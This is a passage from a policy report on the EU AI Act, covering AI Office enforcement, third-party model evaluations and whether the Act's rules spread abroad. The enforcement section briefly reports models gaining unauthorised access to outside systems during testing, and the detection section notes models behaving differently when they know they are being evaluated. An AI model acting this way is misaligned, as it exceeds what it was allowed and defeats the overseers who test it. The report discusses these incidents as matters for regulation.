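A short list of extreme dangers is defensible if other rules cover the rest. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards expect the Commission to leave most discrimination to the rules for high-risk systems, at least at first. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, and they cover particular uses rather than the combined effect of a widely used model.

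The Act's definition of risk assumes that somebody can foresee the harms and estimate their likelihood. In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) argues that this assumption fails for general-purpose models, whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use them, and can give regulators false confidence. Papadatos, by contrast, counts such estimates among the Code's main advances. Both have a point. Others can challenge a written scenario with a stated probability, but including a weakly supported estimate in a report to the AI Office does not make it more reliable.

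### The first months of enforcement

Just before the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began in August 2026, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the responsible unit at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, in a parliamentary reply, put the AI safety unit at more than 40 of the AI Office's over 140 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office as significantly under-resourced and cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June.

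The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

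Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during tests and the Act exempts research. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, it will have to settle part of the argument about internal deployment. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and there were no reports of a formal decision or a fine.

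### Whether the AI Office can detect a dangerous model in time

Before a model is released, the AI Office depends largely on the provider for evidence about it. The provider runs or commissions the tests, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, and no authority has to approve the release. A dangerous model could be released because the provider conceals information or because tests done in good faith miss the danger.

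Even tests done honestly may well miss dangerous capabilities. When the Code came out in July 2025, CSET cited a report that fewer than half of the companies reviewed had disclosed substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. CSET added that even those tests appeared to lack validity. The Code should lead to more testing, but improving the tests is harder. Apollo Research warns that a model's awareness of being evaluated can undermine an assessment, and argues that evaluators need deeper access to its internal workings.

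Outsiders can also test models. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present an index by the group EuroSafeAI that covers the Code's four compulsory risks. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, rewording the questions and placing them in simulated work situations. Provider grades ranged from B+ for Anthropic to F+ for the French company Mistral. When only a model's worst answer to each item counted, scores fell by 14 to 37 points, so a good average can hide serious lapses.

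The grades are limited evidence of danger. A model that readily complies with a harmful request may lack the skill to help much. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best grades, marked many of the answers, although they agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Emmerson and colleagues say the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. The index also depends on access to the models, which outsiders usually get only at release.

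In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing power and test results, and to use fines and removal from the market where necessary.

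The AI Office can already legally demand access to a model and evaluate it, but it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after the companies had disclosed them. Regulators can learn from small early failures this way, but not if a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, or if a company never releases the model and believes the Act does not cover it. To catch such a model, the AI Office would have to check the provider's evidence before anything went wrong. With about 40 people, it could probably do so thoroughly for only a few models at a time.

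## Whether the Act will set rules for the rest of the world

European politicians wanted an AI law that would influence rules well beyond Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung note in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that in 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for a GDPR for AI. Companies and governments outside Europe had adopted much of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, without any treaty requiring them to. Scholars disagree about whether that can happen again with AI.

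### Bradford's theory

The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford named this pattern. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that markets can carry EU rules abroad and that other governments can do little to stop them. According to Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview, a jurisdiction has this power only if five conditions hold together:

1. Its market is so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to leave.
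2. It has institutions with the expertise and authority to regulate.
3. It has the political will to make strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot move away. Investors can take their capital to a laxer country, but consumers stay where they are.
5. Companies cannot split what they do by region, or find that it does not pay.

Bradford relies most on the fifth condition and gives several reasons why it may hold. Some are legal, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Others are technical, as when engineers build privacy settings into a product's design, or economic, because one production line can cost less than two. Some companies also keep a single version to protect their reputation, because customers elsewhere would resent getting less protection than Europeans.

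The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide for such reasons, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) explains that the de facto effect can lead to the de jure one because exporters that already follow EU rules lobby their own governments to impose them on domestic competitors too. Governments also copy EU law because it is detailed and already drafted.

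Data protection shows both forms. Apple and Microsoft broadly use the GDPR as their global privacy standard, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) traces data protection laws in California and Brazil partly to the GDPR.

Some writers use "Brussels effect" more loosely than Bradford does. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts the law's direct reach over foreign companies as one of four "Brussels effects". The Act does bind a Californian company that sells a hiring tool in France, but Bradford's theory is about whether the company then changes the tool it sells in Texas.

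### Bradford's view of AI

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford described a contest between a market-led American model, a state-led Chinese one and a rights-based European one. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, still finds this division useful, although power has since spread to more countries. Bradford wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" and expected the European model to win out over the American one in democracies. The book appeared before the final Act, and Crum points out that it never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model.

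By August 2025 Bradford was more cautious. Bradford wrote in *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*, an opinion article first published in the New York Times and republished in The Salt Lake Tribune, that the effect "could at least partly hold" for AI if Europe withstood pressure from Washington and from its own companies. Bradford noted that Brussels had made no concessions on technology rules in its recent trade deal with the United States. Three months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

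### What companies can limit to Europe

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed case for an effect, working from the 2021 draft. They treat the company's decision as a comparison of costs. In simplified form, a company that stays in the EU will sell one compliant version everywhere if

D > C + L

where D is the cost of developing and maintaining a second version for other markets, C is the extra cost of compliance outside the EU, and L is the profit lost there because the compliant version is dearer or works less well. D is large when compliance affects an early design choice, because the company then has to maintain two separate products from that point on.

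On this basis, Siegmann and Anderljung expected an effect for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some biometric systems. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and for many government uses. They also expected some requirements, including those on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity, to spread beyond the EU more easily than others. They considered the effect particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

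In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022), Engler expected the Act to have less influence abroad. Engler agreed that it would affect how mass-produced goods are made worldwide, since a factory saves money by making every robotic arm the same way. But European standards often draw on international ones, which foreign manufacturers and governments help to write, so the EU would not be setting those rules alone.

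Engler argues that the Act's effect on hiring software outside Europe depends on how the vendor builds the software. LinkedIn matches people and jobs across a single international network, so separating out a European version would be hard. A firm that builds CV-ranking models for individual clients already makes different ones for different languages and jobs. It might keep performance logs everywhere, because logging is cheap once someone has written the code, but drop careful data cleaning and the more expensive human oversight for clients outside Europe.

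Companies can easily add notices or leave them out. Engler expected websites to tell all visitors that a chatbot is a machine, because a separate European chatbot would not be worth the effort. Phone apps often have national versions, so their notices might appear only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would keep labels on AI-generated content worldwide, since removing them could look dishonest.

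The Act's bans are the easiest part to confine to Europe. Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that a company can keep selling a prohibited system wherever it is legal. They consider the rules for general-purpose models hard to confine, because few companies have the data and computing power to train such a model, and smaller firms build on the result. Those firms cannot produce a European version of a model they do not control, and even its developer may find a second version too expensive.

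That argument is strong for anything that shapes the model itself. A developer trains a model once, and a test showing that it can help someone make a pathogen is equally informative in every country. Security measures that stop thieves from copying the model also protect everyone. But a developer can still release a model in the United States first and finish the European paperwork later, or restrict a risky feature only for European users. Meta's 2024 licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU, even though the model was the same everywhere. The Code's safety chapter could therefore improve testing worldwide without stopping a company from releasing a model elsewhere that it would hold back in Europe.

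### What companies have done so far

In August 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* predicted that large American developers would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even at home. By August 2025, several of them had at least signed the EU's Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as had the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Bradford reports that it sought the Trump administration's help against European regulation. No Chinese developer had signed.

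Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows that a company wants an easy route to compliance in Europe. It is weak evidence of how the company behaves elsewhere, especially since several signatories already had safety policies that covered their models worldwide.

A Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies provides broader evidence. Its main finding, which Hajdari reported in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* in July 2026, is that 47% of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. American firms are the largest national group among them. The study calls this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but visible.

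Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those referred to the Act. The 47% of that group based outside the EU therefore make up about 3% of the sample, or roughly 96 companies. Hajdari describes such firms as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a foreign headquarters does not exempt a company that sells AI in Europe, so many of the 96 may be describing a law that binds them.

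One of the study's results fits Bradford's theory more closely. Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. Yet only 12.4% of all companies required a human to review individual AI decisions, and even among those most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article on the study in The Brussels Times, welcomes the figures but warns that "influence is not the same as impact". It also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws with Europe-only products or services.

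### What other governments have copied

In 2025, Bologa looked for laws outside the EU modelled on the Act and found few (*Burying the Brussels Effect*, CEPA). The table combines these findings with those from Almada's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). Bologa listed Canada's bill as still under discussion, but it had lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

| Jurisdiction | Position in 2025 | Relation to the EU Act |
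|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 | Similar language on risk and transparency, much lighter duties |
| Brazil | Bill before the lower house after Senate approval | Similar risk categories; industry had weakened some provisions |
| Canada | Bill of 2022 lapsed | Similar approach based on risk |
| Peru | Two AI laws | Close to the EU model; analysts doubted enforcement |
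| Colorado | Law adopted in 2024 | US lawyers saw EU influence |
| Norway | Adopting the Act itself | Belongs to the EU's single market through a treaty |
| Switzerland | Limited changes to existing laws | Rejected the Act's approach but wanted compatibility |
| Japan, Singapore | Mostly voluntary or flexible rules | Little |

Norway is weak evidence for Bradford's argument, because its treaty with the EU normally requires it to adopt single-market law. South Korea is the most disputed case. Bradford calls its law, which took effect in January 2026, "a version of the A.I. Act", but Bologa stresses that developers of "high-impact" systems need no outside audit before launch, that the law does not ban practices such as social profiling, and that fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000. Korea adopted some of the EU's categories but not the product-safety procedure that accompanies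 them.

One explanation is that the Act is hard to copy. Bologa cites Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, who describes a "patchwork effect": the law combines product checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even European lawyers struggle to follow. It has 113 articles and 13 annexes. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, adds that the Act depends on EU institutions and reflects political compromises peculiar to Europe. A country that copied the rules on high-risk systems would also need standards bodies, certification firms and supervisors able to apply them. Bologa also mentions cost, since companies must pay for assessments and documentation before they can sell their systems.

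California's SB 53 resembles the Code of Practice more closely than most of these laws resemble the Act. Signed in September 2025, it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But its origins seem mainly American. It followed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold ten times the EU's and the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order. European and Californian drafters could both draw on safety policies that AI companies had already published, which may explain much of the resemblance.

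Crum explains this kind of partial overlap with a theory called experimentalist governance, in which several jurisdictions face the same problem, none knows which rules will work, and no one is in charge. They watch each other and copy selectively. Crum thinks this describes AI regulation better than the Brussels effect does, because the risks of AI are less well understood than those to privacy were and because the Act leaves many of its requirements open. The EU also borrows from others. The Act's definition of an AI system, for example, draws on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

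The theory is less precise than Bradford's, since almost any mixture of similar and different laws would fit it. Still, it explains South Korea better than a theory in which the strictest regulator prevails.

### Success as a problem

Almada and Radu think wide adoption of the Act could harm the values it is meant to protect. They agree with critics that product-safety law protects fundamental rights poorly, and they argue that a Brussels effect would spread this weakness to other countries.

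The Act's rules could spread beyond the EU through companies or governments. The EU has a reputation for strict rules, so companies and the public may assume that a system that meets European standards respects people's rights. Developers would then neglect whatever the standards leave out. Governments could also copy the Act because they lack the expertise to write their own law, although most have more freedom than the EU, which had to base the Act largely on its power over the internal market. Almada and Radu consider such copying less likely than the effect through companies.

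They also criticise the EU's conduct in the talks on an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. An early draft of the convention started from principles such as equality and human dignity that would apply to all AI within its scope. The EU sought to bring the convention into line with the Act. In their view, the EU was weakening a treaty that could have made up for the Act's gaps.

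So far the copying has been too limited to do much of this damage. The concern is strongest for a country like Peru, if it adopts European categories without having authorities that can enforce them.

### American pressure and the European delay

American officials have attacked the Act directly. Vice President JD Vance called it "excessive" in 2025. After the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus that November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it did not go far enough and made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes to digital rules. Allison and Rugova, writing for CEPA, call this pressure a "Washington Pull". They say, though, that Lutnick's demands concerned the EU's laws on digital markets and online content rather than the AI Act, and that Europe's own worries about competitiveness also contributed to the Omnibus.

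Bradford argued in 2014 that foreign governments could do little against EU rules and that the greatest check on those rules would come from inside the EU. The Omnibus partly supports this. European companies and politicians wanted relief too, and the missing standards gave legislators a practical reason to grant it. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and the AI Office has since used its powers to question two American developers.

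The delay, however, affects the rules for high-risk systems, where Siegmann and Anderljung predicted the strongest effect outside the EU. Those rules will not start to apply until December 2027, and until then vendors have less reason to build a compliant version even for Europe.

Nagrath (2026) also criticizes the Act's reach, from an American perspective, in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a post for ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. Nagrath argues that US firms bear most of the compliance costs and the risk of fines because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe, and that this could deter American investment and help China catch up. Nagrath wants the EU to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington.

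Complying with the Act does cost companies money, and a Brussels effect would raise that cost by extending compliance to sales outside Europe. But European developers such as Mistral face the same duties, and American firms pay more in total largely because they sell more. The argument about China is weaker, because Chinese developers must also follow the Act if they sell in Europe, and Bradford notes that the Chinese government imposes binding rules at home.

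### Global talks

Governments could also agree on common rules. Bradford expects the EU to turn to negotiation where the market effect fails to reach the countries that matter to its exporters. Negotiation is much harder, because states must agree on rules and then enforce them. The statement from the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 echoed many of the Act's concerns without citing it, and the United States and Britain declined to sign.

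In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The most prominent recent plan for common rules is British. According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "center stage" and then develop a "new global code". Britain itself has no general AI law, and its AI minister has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". If the code succeeds, it may contain ideas from the Act, but it will spread through diplomacy rather than through the European market.

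### European influence or parallel development

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in September that the United States is reaching the same protections as the EU through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). If American judges and legislators are responding to the same harms as the EU, similar rules could appear in both places even if Brussels had done nothing, which makes the Brussels effect hard to identify.

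Details peculiar to the EU are better evidence of EU influence than general similarity. A foreign law that repeats the Act's list of high-risk uses has probably copied it, whereas one that only uses the term "high-impact" AI may not have. The same goes for companies. Before the Code, Anthropic's safety policy did not address manipulation. If Anthropic began testing for it even in models it did not offer in Europe, the Code would be a likely reason. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons would be much weaker evidence, because companies were doing so before the Code existed.

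The postponement also gives researchers a way to test whether EU law is the reason vendors document and test their systems. Some makers of hiring tools were preparing for August 2026 and now have 16 more months. If good engineers would do this work anyway, as one recruitment company told Hacker and colleagues, the delay should make little difference to their products. If EU law was the reason, vendors with European customers would probably slow the work now and resume it in 2027, while vendors without European customers would not. Researchers would have to examine the tools sold outside Europe, since a company can easily mention the Act in a policy document without changing its products.
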